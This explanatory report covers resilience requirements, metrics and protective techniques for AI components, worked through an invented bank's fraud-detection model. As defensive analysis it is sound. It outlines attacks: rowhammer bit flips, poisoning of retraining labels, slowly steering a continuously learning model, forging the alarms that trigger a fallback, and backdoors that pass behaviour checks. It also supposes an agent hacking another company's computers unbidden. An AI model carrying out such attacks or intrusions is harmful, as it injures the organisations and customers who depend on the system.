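A trained model is a large set of numbers in a computer's memory, and hardware faults can change them. Physical damage causes permanent faults, such as a data line stuck at 0 or 1. Transient faults, such as a bit flipped by radiation or unstable power, are far more common. Many have no noticeable effect, but if a flipped bit changes an important parameter, the model can suddenly start giving wrong answers while the program keeps running.

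Attackers can cause the same faults with lasers, or with "rowhammer" attacks that access one region of memory so often that a neighbouring bit flips. They can make a crude change that pushes the model towards one answer, or search for subtler changes that leave its other answers intact. Each additional bit takes effort to flip, so Moskalenko and colleagues want networks to tolerate enough flipped bits to make such attacks impractical. The threat matters most for devices that strangers can physically reach, such as roadside cameras.

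### The surrounding software

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) defines 23 failure modes of AI systems with several components, based on 150 incidents in working systems. The researchers then built a six-component system, in which a language model answers questions using document search and other tools, and injected one fault for each failure mode. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each protective measure, recording among other things how many components the failure reached and how long it took to detect.

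One injected fault was a secret swap of the embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that the system can find similar documents. After the swap, the numbers already in the index no longer match those for new questions, so the search can return the wrong documents to the language model, which is itself unchanged. Other faults included numbers that lost precision when passed between programs and small delays that added up to timeouts. Injecting such faults is a good way to learn how they spread, but it doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

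*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) compares disruption in AI systems to "grey failure" in distributed computing, where a component only partly works, and argues that this is normal for AI. Suppliers can also cause disruption by changing a component without notice.

The list also includes conventional hacking. According to the National Academies' committee, threats such as software vulnerabilities and disloyal insiders often outweigh the new, AI-specific ones. For example, a thief who can log in to a bank's payment system doesn't need to fool its fraud model.

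### Disturbances that need a learner

Some disturbances affect only systems that learn from their own operation. One is the feedback loop, in which a model's decisions shape the data that trains its successor.

Suppose the invented bank labels every payment blocked by its model as fraud. On a normal day, the model blocks 1,800 fraudulent payments. If it wrongly blocks one honest payment in a thousand, another 998 payments enter the training data as fraud. Victims later report the 200 frauds that the model missed. A third of the bank's examples of fraud are then honest payments, unless customers complain and someone corrects the labels. The next model learns to block more payments like these, and this produces more false labels. If the bank tests the model against those labels, the model will look more accurate than it is. A model that already blocked too many of the payments that immigrants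 send home could get steadily worse.

If the bank instead leaves blocked payments out of the training data, the new model trains on the 200 daily frauds that the old model missed and none of the 1,800 that it caught, so it may lose the ability to catch the most common kinds of fraud. Both problems are unintended and develop slowly.

Attackers can also poison a model's updates. A bank that retrains its model every week gives them a weekly opportunity, and anyone who can make a payment or report a fraud can contribute data. The National Academies' committee considers this risk inherent in retraining on data from operations, because adversaries who supply some of the data can make the model drift in their favor.

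The risk is greater if a component keeps learning during use. With weekly retraining, developers can test each version before release. A component that adapts continuously has no such checkpoint unless its designers add one. An attacker can then steer it in small steps that look like ordinary drift. Comparing each version only with the previous one would not show how far the model had moved over a year.

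Measurements of how learning systems cope with such attacks seem scarce. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a laboratory test by Faddi and colleagues (2025), who trained an image classifier, attacked it with two standard methods at set strengths, and tracked its errors through retraining. Accuracy could fall and then recover, which is encouraging, but the test used only those methods and strengths, whereas a real attacker could respond to each retraining with a new attack. The images also came from a standard research collection, and the National Academies' committee considers such benchmarks inadequate for simulating attacks in operation.

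In all these cases something disturbs the learned component, but the component can also cause the disturbance. For example, an AI agent that can run programs and reach the internet might break into another company's computers while working on a task, although nobody told it to. Moskalenko and colleagues foresee people directing AI systems to attack other AI systems, but their three types have no obvious place for a component that attacks without such an order. STPA handles this case more easily because analysts examine every action the component can take, whatever the reason for it. Their diagram still has to include everything the component can reach.

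### Starting from attackers or from losses

Threat-informed security starts with who might attack, what they want, and what they can do. Its great advantage is that it accounts for attackers' ability to choose. An adversary can probe for exactly the conditions that testers did not cover, as *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out, whereas bad weather cannot. A model that fails on one input in a million may be good enough when inputs arise by chance, but an attacker who finds that input can send it a thousand times.

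This approach depends on knowing the attackers, but little is known about those who target learned components. DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes attacks on military AI as unproven in operational settings and the real security risks as largely unknown. The National Academies' committee found that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against new ones. A team that thinks only about attackers may also overlook accidental disturbances, such as a dirty sensor.

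Loss-driven engineers reply that they don't need to predict the attacker. Beling calls the steps from a loss scenario to the loss the "adversity chain". Resilience mechanisms break that chain, whatever started it. If a model misses too much fraud, the bank can switch to its written rules without finding out whether thieves, a broken data feed or poisoned labels caused the problem.

But a bank that ignores intent can overlook attacks on the remedy. Suppose thieves learn which warning signs make the bank switch to its written rules, and forge them while the model is working well. The catch rate falls from 90% to 65%, and 500 more frauds a day get through. The catch rate is still above the 60% floor, so an engineer who checked only the floor would record a successful response. Thieves could also prepare a fraud that the rules miss and then trigger the switch. An accidental false alarm would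 also cost the bank money, but nobody would have prepared a fraud to exploit it.

The two camps differ less in practice than in how they describe themselves. Beling's method includes a "red team" of attack experts who estimate how likely different attacks are, and its users choose protections against the most likely attacks that could cause the most serious losses. The method is threat-agnostic only when its users list what could go wrong, not when they decide what to spend money on. That seems sensible, as long as they treat the estimates as guesses and don't drop a severe loss just because nobody can name an attacker.

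In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) start from weaknesses instead. They examined each part of generative AI systems, from training data to user interfaces, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. Both camps can use such an inventory to check for what they have missed, though analysts still have to work out which weaknesses could lead to a loss in their own system.

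*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, calls for an exhaustive taxonomy of perturbations for each domain, with their root causes and possible remedies. Tailoring the list to each domain is a good idea, but an exhaustive list is probably impossible. *Exploring System Resiliency and Supporting Design Methods* (2020) shows how quickly combinations of fault types grow into a "dense and puzzling matrix".

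A shorter list can serve both methods if each entry records the loss as well as the possible causes. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends something similar for security tests. Each test case should specify the attacker's capability, the system's initial state, the manipulation, the expected and observed behaviour, and the objective that the attack violates. If an engineer replaces the attacker's capability with an accidental cause, most of the record still applies. For the bank, some entries might be:

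| Where it enters | Disturbance | Accidental cause | What an attacker would need | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in use | Fraud looks like honest spending | Customers' habits change | Many trial payments | Money stolen |
| Training data and labels | Honest payments carry fraud labels | Staff mislabel them | Accounts from which to report false frauds | Customers blocked |
| Learning process | The model neglects rare kinds of fraud | A developer chooses poor settings | Access to the training software | Money stolen |
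| Stored parameters | The model changes after testing | A memory fault | Access to the server | Either |
| Surrounding software | The model receives wrong data | A supplier changes a field | Access to the data feed | Either |
| Surrounding software | The bank switches to the written rules without need | A false alarm | Knowledge of the warning signs and a way to forge them | Money stolen |

A loss analyst can start with the losses on the right of the table and ask what would prevent each one, whatever its cause. A security analyst can ask who has what an attacker would need. Filing false fraud reports, for example, requires only a few customer accounts, while changing the stored parameters requires access that few outsiders have. The bank should also add an entry for a fall in performance that nobody can explain. The security analyst can do little with this entry, but the bank can still decide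 how large a fall it will tolerate and how soon somebody must act.

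## Setting measurable resilience requirements

The requirements that the bank derived from its losses are still incomplete. For example, the fraud team must switch to the written rules "within a set time", but the bank has not specified that time. To complete the requirements, the bank has to know how much harm each day of delay does, and it needs measures that a tester can check.

It also has to decide the minimum performance it will accept under adverse conditions. ISO/IEC (2024), a draft standard finalized in 2026, notes that what a system must deliver under adversity can differ from what it must deliver normally. The bank's 60% floor is one such minimum, as are the "impact tolerances" that British financial regulators require firms to set.

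### The resilience curve

A resilience curve plots performance over time through a disturbance. The line typically runs level, drops, stays low for a while and climbs back. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) prefers the name "performance curve" because the vertical axis measures performance.

*Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts the measures that engineers take from such curves into magnitudes, durations, areas and rates. Five of them matter most for a requirement:

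- Depth of loss is normal performance minus the lowest performance reached.
- Time to detect runs from the fall in performance until a person or a monitor recognises it.
- Time to recover runs from the fall until performance is back at a stated level. In tests of adaptation to drift, Moskalenko and colleagues set that level at 95% of the earlier performance.
- Time below the floor is the total time during which the service does not count as delivered.
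- The area ratio R compares the area under the actual curve with the area under a normal one.

If P(*t*) is actual performance at time *t*, and P₀(*t*) is what performance would have been without the disturbance, then over a stated window

R = ∫ P(*t*) d*t* / ∫ P₀(*t*) d*t*

An R of 1 means that the disturbance caused no overall loss of performance. The difference between the two integrals is the cumulative loss, L. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) uses discrete time steps, and L combines the depth and duration of the shortfall. For the bank, with one step a day, L is the number of extra frauds it misses.

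Resilience requirements should set a separate limit on time to detect. INCOSE's slides advise engineers to observe the system rather than the adversary, and they list time to detect among the things engineers can then specify and test.

Researchers who work on learning systems often measure time in iterations or amounts of data instead of days. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, counts iterations of a system that learns in use, and Moskalenko and colleagues count data or mini-batches, the small groups of examples on which a model trains. These units are good for comparing algorithms, but a requirement should use calendar time, because fifty mini-batches may take a minute, or more than a month if the labels take 30 days to arrive.

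### The bank's curve

The bank normally misses 200 frauds a day. After the thieves change their method, it misses 800 more a day with the model and 500 more with the written rules.

Suppose the bank notices after four days, switches to the rules at once, and needs six more days to put a repaired model into service. The usual labels will not have arrived by then, so staff must phone customers about suspicious payments to collect examples of the new method. The bank misses 4 × 800 + 6 × 500 = 6,200 extra frauds. With no fallback, it would miss 10 × 800 = 8,000 over the same ten days.

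The area ratio with the fallback is (4 × 50 + 6 × 65) / (10 × 90) = 590/900, or 0.66. Without the fallback it is 500/900, or 0.56. In a third case, the bank notices after one day and still takes six days to make the repair, resulting in 800 + 3,000 = 3,800 extra frauds.

| Measure | Noticed after 4 days, fallback | Noticed after 4 days, no fallback | Noticed after 1 day, fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
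| Depth of loss | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| Time to recover | 10 days | 10 days | 7 days |
| Time below the floor | 4 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| Extra frauds missed | 6,200 | 8,000 | 3,800 |
| R over ten days | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The depth of loss and the time to recover are the same with and without the fallback, so a bank that measured only those two would conclude that its written rules had achieved nothing.

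With the fallback, the bank misses 800 extra frauds for each day before it notices the problem and 500 for each day of repair. Noticing a day sooner therefore helps more than repairing a day faster. If the rules were improved to catch 75% of frauds, the bank would miss 200 fewer a day for six days, or 1,200 in total. If it noticed the problem two days sooner, it would miss 1,600 fewer.

### Choosing the window and the baseline

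R means little unless the requirement states the period over which it is measured. Moskalenko and colleagues base this period on the average interval between disturbances. If thieves change their method every 90 days, the bank's R over that period is 0.96 with the fallback and 0.95 without it. The difference is small because 80 of the 90 days are ordinary.

*Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) ends the window when performance is fully restored. This excludes ordinary days, but it can give a slow repair a higher R than a fast one. If the bank took 60 days instead of six to finish its repair, it would miss 33,200 more frauds, yet R would rise from 0.66 to 0.71 because the window would consist mostly of days at 65%.

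It can also be hard to say when a disturbance began. Strzoda and colleagues point out that when analysts mark the stages of a curve by hand, others can't easily reproduce the results. They trained machine-learning models to mark the stages, using simulated failures in wireless networks, and then tested them on 270 simulations of an airport in severe weather. The best estimates of the cumulative loss, L, were off by less than 2% on average, but those of R were off by almost 10%. The airport's performance fell gradually, so the models placed the start too late and cut off a stretch when performance was still high. L hardly changed because little had been lost during that stretch.

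All of that data came from simulations of a single disruption followed by full recovery, but gradual drift is likely to cause the same problem. In the bank example, if an analyst dates the thieves' switch two days too early, R rises from 0.66 to 0.71, while the number of extra frauds stays at 6,200. Reporting the loss itself alongside the ratio is therefore safer.

The baseline is especially hard to set for learned components, because nobody knows exactly what normal performance is once conditions have changed. If the model's catch rate slips by one percentage point a month and the bank uses each month's rate as the baseline for the next, R stays at about 0.99 even though the catch rate has fallen to 78% after a year. The bank should set the baseline when it accepts the system and change it only by an explicit decision.

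### Averages, combined scores and repeated shocks

In *RESMETRIC*, Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) present a software tool that calculates many of these measures from a record of performance scaled from 0 to 1. They warn that a deep, short dip and a shallow, long one can have the same area. For example, if the bank caught no fraud for just under three and a half days and then went back to 90%, its R over ten days would also be 0.66. In some systems the short dip is the more dangerous one. An emergency brake that failed to respond to obstacles for two seconds in a ten-hour drive could cause a fatal crash, but its R would still be above 0.9999.

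RESMETRIC therefore also reports the lowest performance, the time below a threshold and the number of times performance fell below it. It has two measures of recovery. "Adaptive capacity" is performance after the dip divided by performance before it, and "recovery ability" is the performance regained divided by the performance lost. If the bank's repaired model caught only 85%, adaptive capacity would be 0.94 and recovery ability would be 0.88.

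Requirements based on recovery rates need care, because a deeper loss can produce a higher rate. Moskalenko and colleagues estimate average "rapidity" as the depth of the loss divided by the recovery time. If one model's performance falls from 100% to 10% and another's falls from 100% to 50%, and both take the same time to recover, the first has nearly twice the rapidity, although its failure did far more harm.

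The tool can also multiply several measures into one score. Koenig and colleagues acknowledge that the factor for speed has no limit while the others do, so the product weights the factors in a way that nobody chose. An engineer also can't tell from a change in the score which factor changed. It would be odd to write this score into a contract, since the supplier could raise it by improving whichever factor was cheapest to improve.

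Adaptation, the last part of resilience, can be observed only over several disturbances. RESMETRIC has a score for "antifragility", defined as resilience improving from one shock to the next. The score is 0 if the chosen measure falls every time and between 0 and 1 if it sometimes rises and sometimes falls. If the measure never falls, the score is 1 plus the average rate of improvement.

This score can rank worse systems above better ones. A model whose lowest catch rate in three successive shocks is 30%, 35% and 40% scores above 1, while one that falls only to 80%, 79% and 78% scores 0. Koenig and colleagues found the same problem when they compared four classifiers of gas-sensor readings. The classifier that was never retrained had the highest antifragility score, even though it was below the 80% threshold throughout. With a different method of identifying dips, another classifier had only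 one dip and so no score. They conclude that this naive measure may be insufficient. Improvement over time is worth tracking only among systems that already meet the floor.

Averaging over tests raises similar problems. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey measures for AI agents, which are programs that let a model act through software tools. One measure averages success over all perturbations, while a stricter one counts a task only if the agent succeeds under every perturbation. If an agent fails each task under one perturbation in ten, the average is 0.9 and the strict score is 0. Other measures in the survey divide accuracy under faults by normal accuracy and do not include recovery time.

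A single performance measure can also leave out one of the losses. If the written rules wrongly block three honest payments in a thousand and the model blocks one, using the rules for six days blocks about 12,000 more honest payments than the model would, to prevent 1,800 frauds. The curve of catch rates doesn't show those blocked payments, so the bank needs a second curve for honest payments.

### How much degradation a system can tolerate

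*Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience* (Matei and Zhenirovskyy, 2026) measures how many combinations of damage a system can tolerate, rather than following a disturbance through time. Each kind of degradation gets a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete failure), so *n* kinds form an *n*-dimensional cube. The resilience capacity is the set of points in this cube at which the system still meets every requirement, and its volume is the score. A volume close to 1 means that the system tolerates nearly all combinations of these degradations.

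Matei and Zhenirovskyy's example is a factory line with about 110 machines and 40 types of part. A point in the cube represents how much the machines are slowed, and it counts as tolerable if a calculation finds production rates that still meet the weekly demand. The calculation is simplified, so it can count some points as tolerable even though no workable schedule exists for them. Because there are far too many points to check, they trained a classifier, choosing new training points where it was least certain. After 2,561 training points, it labelled about 90% of test points correctly, compared with 71% for a baseline that used random sampling.

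The capacity is introduced as the degradations from which a system can recover, but its formal definition doesn't include recovery time. It considers only whether a point meets the requirements, so the measure is closer to robustness than to resilience, although the factory may have to move work between machines to stay within its capacity.

The volume can mislead because it counts every combination of damage equally. In the bank's case, the two degradations are the share of its normal catch that the model loses and the share that the rules lose. The model alone stays above the floor if it loses no more than a third, so the volume is 0.33. The rules stay above the floor only if they lose no more than one-thirteenth, so adding them as a fallback raises the volume to just 0.38. But if the disturbances that hurt the model usually don't affect the rules, the fallback will keep the catch above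 the floor almost every time.

### Paying for resilience with normal performance

Resilience can cost performance on ordinary days. Moskalenko and colleagues describe a way to choose a system's settings, within the available resources, by maximising

ηJ + (1 − η)R

where J is performance under normal conditions, R is the area ratio under disturbance, and η is a weight between 0 and 1.

The formula makes designers state the trade-off, but the result depends heavily on how they measure R. With η at 0.5, the bank's model and fallback together score 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.78, while the written rules alone score 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.825. The rules have an R of 1 because the new fraud method doesn't affect them and the ratio compares them with their own normal performance. By this formula, the bank should scrap its model, even though it would then miss 182,500 more frauds in an undisturbed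 year.

The bank can fix this by expressing both J and R relative to the same 90% catch and setting η to the share of days on which it expects no disturbance. The sum is then the average catch over the year, as a fraction of 90%, and the rules alone score higher only if the bank spends about four-fifths of its days in disturbances like this one. Stakeholders may still want to give R more weight if they judge that one terrible week does more harm than the same losses spread over a year.

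### More than one disturbance

All the figures for the bank so far come from one invented event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that a single curve records only how one event turned out, and that inferring a system's general ability to cope takes several. In neural networks, disturbances of the same size can have very different effects, depending on which parameters a fault hits or which pixels an attacker changes. Moskalenko and colleagues therefore recommend running many trials and reporting the median and the range of the middle half of the results.

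A requirement can also state a probability. *Network resilience* (2020) reports a definition of resilience as the probability that both the loss of performance and the time to full recovery stay within set limits. Unlike R, this definition does not let a good result on one offset a poor result on the other.

Moskalenko and colleagues describe a way to check a probability of this sort for R. The tester sets the lowest acceptable R, the largest acceptable chance of falling short of it, a tolerance *e* on the estimate of that chance, and a significance level δ. The number of trials is then

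N = ln(1/δ) / (2*e*²)

With a tolerance of five percentage points and δ at 0.05, the method requires about 600 trials, each with a complete disturbance and recovery. An extended version can stop sooner if the result is clear. The guarantee covers only disturbances like those in the trials, so choosing which disturbances to test matters as much as the number of trials. A model could pass all 600 trials with simulated changes in spending and still fail when somebody poisons its labels.

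### A good requirement and a bad one

In their SEBoK article, Brtis and colleagues accept that a system may need several metrics. They suggest that engineers who must choose one use the expected availability of the required capability, weighted by each scenario's probability. In the bank example, the required 60% is available for six of the ten days with the fallback and for none without it. This difference is much clearer than the one between 0.66 and 0.56.

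*Patterns for Resilience Requirements* (Brtis, McEvilley and Pennock, 2021) offers a template based partly on real requirements for nuclear plants, aircraft and a space station lifeboat. The template covers the system, the adversity, the stress it puts on the system, the capability affected, the timeframe, any constraints, and a metric with its target. In one example, bad weather cuts off a hospital's outside power. Backup power must reach the life-support circuits within 300 milliseconds, and the hospital must manage for up to 72 hours without maintenance or outside resources.

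Separating the stress from the adversity is especially useful for a learned component. The bank can't describe every method that thieves might invent, but it can say how far the model's catch might fall. Its requirement could read:

> When thieves change their method and the model's catch rate falls to as low as 50%, the fraud system shall recover without waiting for labels, which take 30 days to arrive. It shall catch at least 60% of fraud within 1 day of the fall and at least 85.5% within 7 days. Over the 30 days after the fall, it shall miss no more than 4,000 frauds in total beyond the normal 200 a day, and it shall wrongly block no more than 2 in 1,000 honest payments on any of those days.

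The 85.5% is 95% of the model's normal catch rate. The limit of 4,000 is slightly above the 3,800 that the bank would miss if it noticed after one day. If it took four days to notice, it would fail the first three conditions. The last condition requires the bank to check how many honest payments its rules block before it relies on those rules.

A bad requirement can also contain a number:

> The fraud system shall be resilient to new kinds of fraud, with an R of at least 0.95.

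This requirement doesn't specify the size of the disturbance, the time window, the baseline or the floor, and it doesn't account for honest customers. With a 90-day window, the bank could meet it without any fallback, even after ten days below the floor and 8,000 extra missed frauds.

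## Choosing protective techniques from cyber resiliency

The bank's requirement sets how much fraud its system must catch after a disturbance, and how soon. Its engineers still have to decide what to build. They can choose from a catalogue of protective techniques from cyber resiliency, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2021 as *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2, Revision 1). The catalogue builds on MITRE's 2011 framework.

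### From four goals to fourteen techniques

Like others in this tradition, NIST assumes that an attacker will get past the defences. It adds that organisations can take months or years to discover an intruder, and may never do so. *Cyber Resiliency* (Bodeau, 2022) informally describes the aim as delivering a service during an attack, "possibly at a reduced but effective level". The bank's 60% floor is an example of such a level.

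If intruders can go unnoticed, some defences have to work without detecting them. NIST counts eight of its fourteen cyber resiliency techniques as independent of detection. For example, a server that reloads its software from a clean copy every night removes an intruder even if nobody has noticed the intrusion.

Designers choose techniques in stages, starting from four goals: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. Eight objectives make these goals more specific: prevent or avoid, prepare, continue, constrain (limit the damage), reconstitute (restore what was lost), understand, transform (change the way people work) and re-architect. Designers restate the objectives for their own system and define measures for them. They then choose techniques that serve the objectives and, for each technique, an approach (a particular way of carrying it out).

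The bank, for instance, wants to withstand a change in the thieves' methods. The matching objective is to continue, which for the bank means catching at least 60% of fraud throughout. Diversity is one technique that serves this objective. One approach to diversity is to meet the same requirement in two different ways, as the bank does by keeping its written rules as well as its model.

Twelve of the techniques also help against accidents. The exceptions are deception and unpredictability because, as NIST notes, an event such as a hurricane involves no adversary to mislead.

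### Applying the catalogue to a learned component

NIST's examples include machine learning as a tool for defenders, such as software that responds to an attack when no human operator is available. Its later work on protecting AI draws on a different catalogue, the security controls in SP 800-53. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a project to select and adapt those controls for five uses of AI, including predictive models like the bank's. NIST changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to use the new term. The latest text at that point was still a discussion draft from January, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). A companion document, the Cyber AI Profile, was a preliminary draft when NIST (2026) held a workshop on it that month.

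The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That is worth doing, but the bank's model could still miss half of the fraud if thieves changed their methods, because that change wouldn't compromise any of the three.

MITRE has also worked on the security of machine learning. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021), in *Odyssey*, approach it as a problem of whole systems, and MITRE's ATLAS database collects attacks on AI and ways to mitigate them. One mitigation, in the copy of the database that appears as CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, is to publish little about the models an organisation uses, which fits NIST's definition of deception. But a published mapping of all fourteen techniques to machine learning is hard to find, so designers have to work out their own. For the bank it might look like this:

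| Technique | Meaning | Use at the bank | Difficulty that learning adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive response | Change course quickly as risks change | Switch from the model to the written rules | Thieves can forge the warning signs |
| Analytic monitoring | Watch the system's behaviour continuously | Track inputs, decisions and complaints | The model can fail while every server works normally |
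| Contextual awareness | Keep a current picture of resources, threats and dependencies | Record the data and version behind each decision | It is hard to trace a decision to particular training examples |
| Coordinated protection | Make the defences work together | Rehearse drift and poisoning at the same time | Fast retraining helps against drift but can let in poison |
| Deception | Mislead attackers or hide things from them | Publish little about the model | Attackers can study the model's decisions |
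| Diversity | Use components of different kinds | Keep written rules as well as a model | Different models can learn the same mistakes |
| Dynamic positioning | Move functions and resources around | Move the model between servers | The model makes the same errors on every server |
| Non-persistence | Keep resources only for a limited time | Reload the model from a trusted copy | The copy may be obsolete or already poisoned |
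| Privilege restriction | Limit what users and components may do | Require two people to approve a release | Customers influence the model without special privileges |
| Realignment | Restructure the system around its essential tasks | Remove inputs that add little | A minor input may become important after drift |
| Redundancy | Keep several protected instances | Run a second detector | Both may miss the same fraud |
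| Segmentation | Separate elements by importance and trustworthiness | Keep training apart from live payments | Poisoned data arrives by the permitted route |
| Substantiated integrity | Check critical elements for corruption | Compare the model file with a signed fingerprint | An unaltered file can hold a poisoned model |
| Unpredictability | Make changes at random | Check random payments by hand | Random changes to the model's decisions can hide degradation |

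NIST's advice on realignment includes replacing "poorly understood implementations" with trustworthy ones. It is more workable to read this as limiting learned components to tasks for which nothing simpler is good enough, since taken literally it would rule out every deep neural network.

### Two detectors that miss the same fraud

Redundancy and diversity help only if the instances don't all fail together. NIST warns that diversity can be "more apparent than real", because products from different makers often share software libraries and infrastructure. Models can also share training data.

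Suppose the bank adds a second model and blocks a payment if either model flags it. Each misses 10% of fraud. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If the models' errors are independent, the last term is still 10%, so both models miss the same 1% of fraud, or 20 payments a day. If the second model misses half of what the first misses, both miss the same 5%, or 100 payments a day. The second model still halves the bank's losses, but an engineer who assumed independence would expect only a fifth as many frauds to get through.

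The overlap can also grow when the thieves change their method, which is when the bank most needs the second model. The first model then misses 1,000 frauds a day, 800 more than usual. If the bank trained the second model on the same payments, it may miss all 800 of the additional frauds and half of the usual 200. Both models would then miss 900 frauds a day, and the catch rate would be 55%, below the floor. Even an accurate measurement of the overlap on ordinary days might not have predicted this.

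A second detector also blocks more legitimate payments. If each model wrongly blocks one in a thousand and they never make the same mistake, together they block two in a thousand, the most the bank's requirement allows. The bank would therefore prefer these errors to overlap.

Recent measurements of how often models make the same errors come mostly from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. Buying a second model from another supplier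 may therefore not help much, particularly if both models are accurate.

The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. The bank instead needs the last term in the formula above, which is how often the second model is wrong when the first is. A fraud detector has only two answers, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to the bank's problem. It divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. If the bank's models were independent, both would miss 1% of fraud and at least one would miss 19%, so the score would be 1/19, or about 5%. With the larger overlap, both miss 5% and at least one misses 15%, so the score is 5/15, or 33%.

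Correlated errors also weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the collective "knows" the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right almost 99% of the time.

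*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2 × 0.77)/3, or 85%, of the variance (spread) of a single model's error, compared with 47% at a correlation of 0.2.

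None of these studies tested fraud detectors, so the bank has to measure the overlap on its own confirmed frauds, separately for each new method. It could also try to reduce the overlap by drawing on different sources of information, which is one of NIST's approaches to diversity and seems promising for components that learn their behaviour from data. For example, a detector that examines the receiving account might catch frauds that look normal from the customer's side. The written rules also differ from the model because people wrote them, but those people had probably studied many of the same past frauds.

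Using one language model to check another is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes.

### What an integrity check can establish

Substantiated integrity means checking whether critical parts of a system have been corrupted. The usual tool is a checksum, a short number that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. Safety engineers use simple checksums to catch accidental damage. NIST warns that an attacker can alter the file and then recalculate a simple checksum, so security requires a cryptographic checksum with a digital signature.

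A signed checksum works as well for a model file as for any other file. If the bank also checks the copy in memory, it can catch a flipped bit in the parameters. But an engineer who relies on the check assumes the file was good when somebody signed it. If thieves poisoned the labels before training, the poisoned model will still pass because it has not changed since it was signed.

NIST also includes provenance tracking and behaviour validation. Provenance tracking records where each piece of data came from. It would expose a forged data feed, but not a false fraud report from a real customer's account, because the recorded source is genuine. Behaviour validation compares what a component does with requirements or past patterns. It can catch a crudely poisoned model, but a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. Past behaviour is also a doubtful standard for a model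 that the bank retrains to change its behaviour.

A fixed checksum won't work for a component that continues to learn in use, because its parameters change all the time. The bank could still sign the learning software and periodic snapshots of the model, and keep a log of the data that produced each change.

Engineers sometimes check integrity by having computers vote, as those on NASA's space shuttle did on certain manoeuvres. Copies of one program should agree when they receive the same inputs, so a computer that disagrees is probably faulty. But models that differ enough to be useful as backups disagree even when none is faulty. The bank's two models, with a 5% joint miss rate, disagree on 200 frauds every day. Voting can still decide what to do with a payment, but it doesn't show which model is faulty.

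### Barriers that the training data must cross

Segmentation divides a system so that harm to one part does not spread to the others. Privilege restriction gives each user and component only the access it needs. Both depend on the designer knowing the routes by which harm can spread and being able to close most of them.

Network isolation can't close the most important route for attacking a learned component, which is its training data. A bank can put the computers that train its fraud model on a separate network, but fraud reports from the public must still reach them for the model to learn, and poisoned reports can arrive the same way. Training then mixes the influence of every example into the same parameters, so the bank can't isolate the part of the model that a dishonest customer affected.

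The bank can limit how much influence any one customer has, for instance by capping the number of fraud labels it accepts from a single account before a member of staff reviews them. Thieves would then need more accounts, which would make the attack more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. The bank could also train a separate model for each of ten regions, so that false reports in one wouldn't affect the others. But each model would train on only about 200 frauds a day, so it might take longer to learn to detect a new method.

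The techniques transfer much better to limiting what a model may do with its outputs. The bank can allow its model to hold a payment but not to close an account. Similarly, an AI agent can have permission to read customer records but not to delete them. These limits work whatever the model has learned, and enforcing them doesn't require understanding its parameters, so they are among the few protections that opacity doesn't weaken. The remaining risk is in the actions that the model must have permission to take, such as a fraud model blocking legitimate payments by mistake.

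### Refreshing a model that has aged

Non-persistence means keeping a resource only as long as necessary and then deleting it or replacing it with a fresh one. NIST reasons that a service may have been compromised while running, so it should not run indefinitely. Some systems have to stop briefly for the refresh.

Refreshing ordinary software relies on the trusted copy being as useful as when it was saved. This is usually close enough to true for a payroll program, but for a model it depends on what has happened since. If an attacker alters the bank's model parameters in memory, reloading yesterday's file fixes the problem completely. But if the thieves have changed their method, yesterday's file also catches 50% of fraud, so reloading it every night doesn't catch any more fraudulent payments.

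Poisoning can force a bank to restore an old version of its fraud model. If thieves file false fraud reports and the bank finds out when confirmed labels arrive 30 days later, at least four weekly versions have already trained on the false data, and the newest clean copy is at least a month old. Restoring that copy in a quiet period might lower the catch rate by a percentage point or so, which is worth accepting to remove the poison. Just after thieves change their methods, it could lower the catch rate by 40 points.

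NIST also advises organisations to protect their backups and, when they replicate a resource, to keep the copies synchronised. If a component that learns in use is poisoned, however, synchronisation would copy the poisoning to the backup, so organisations should deliberately keep at least one copy at an earlier version.

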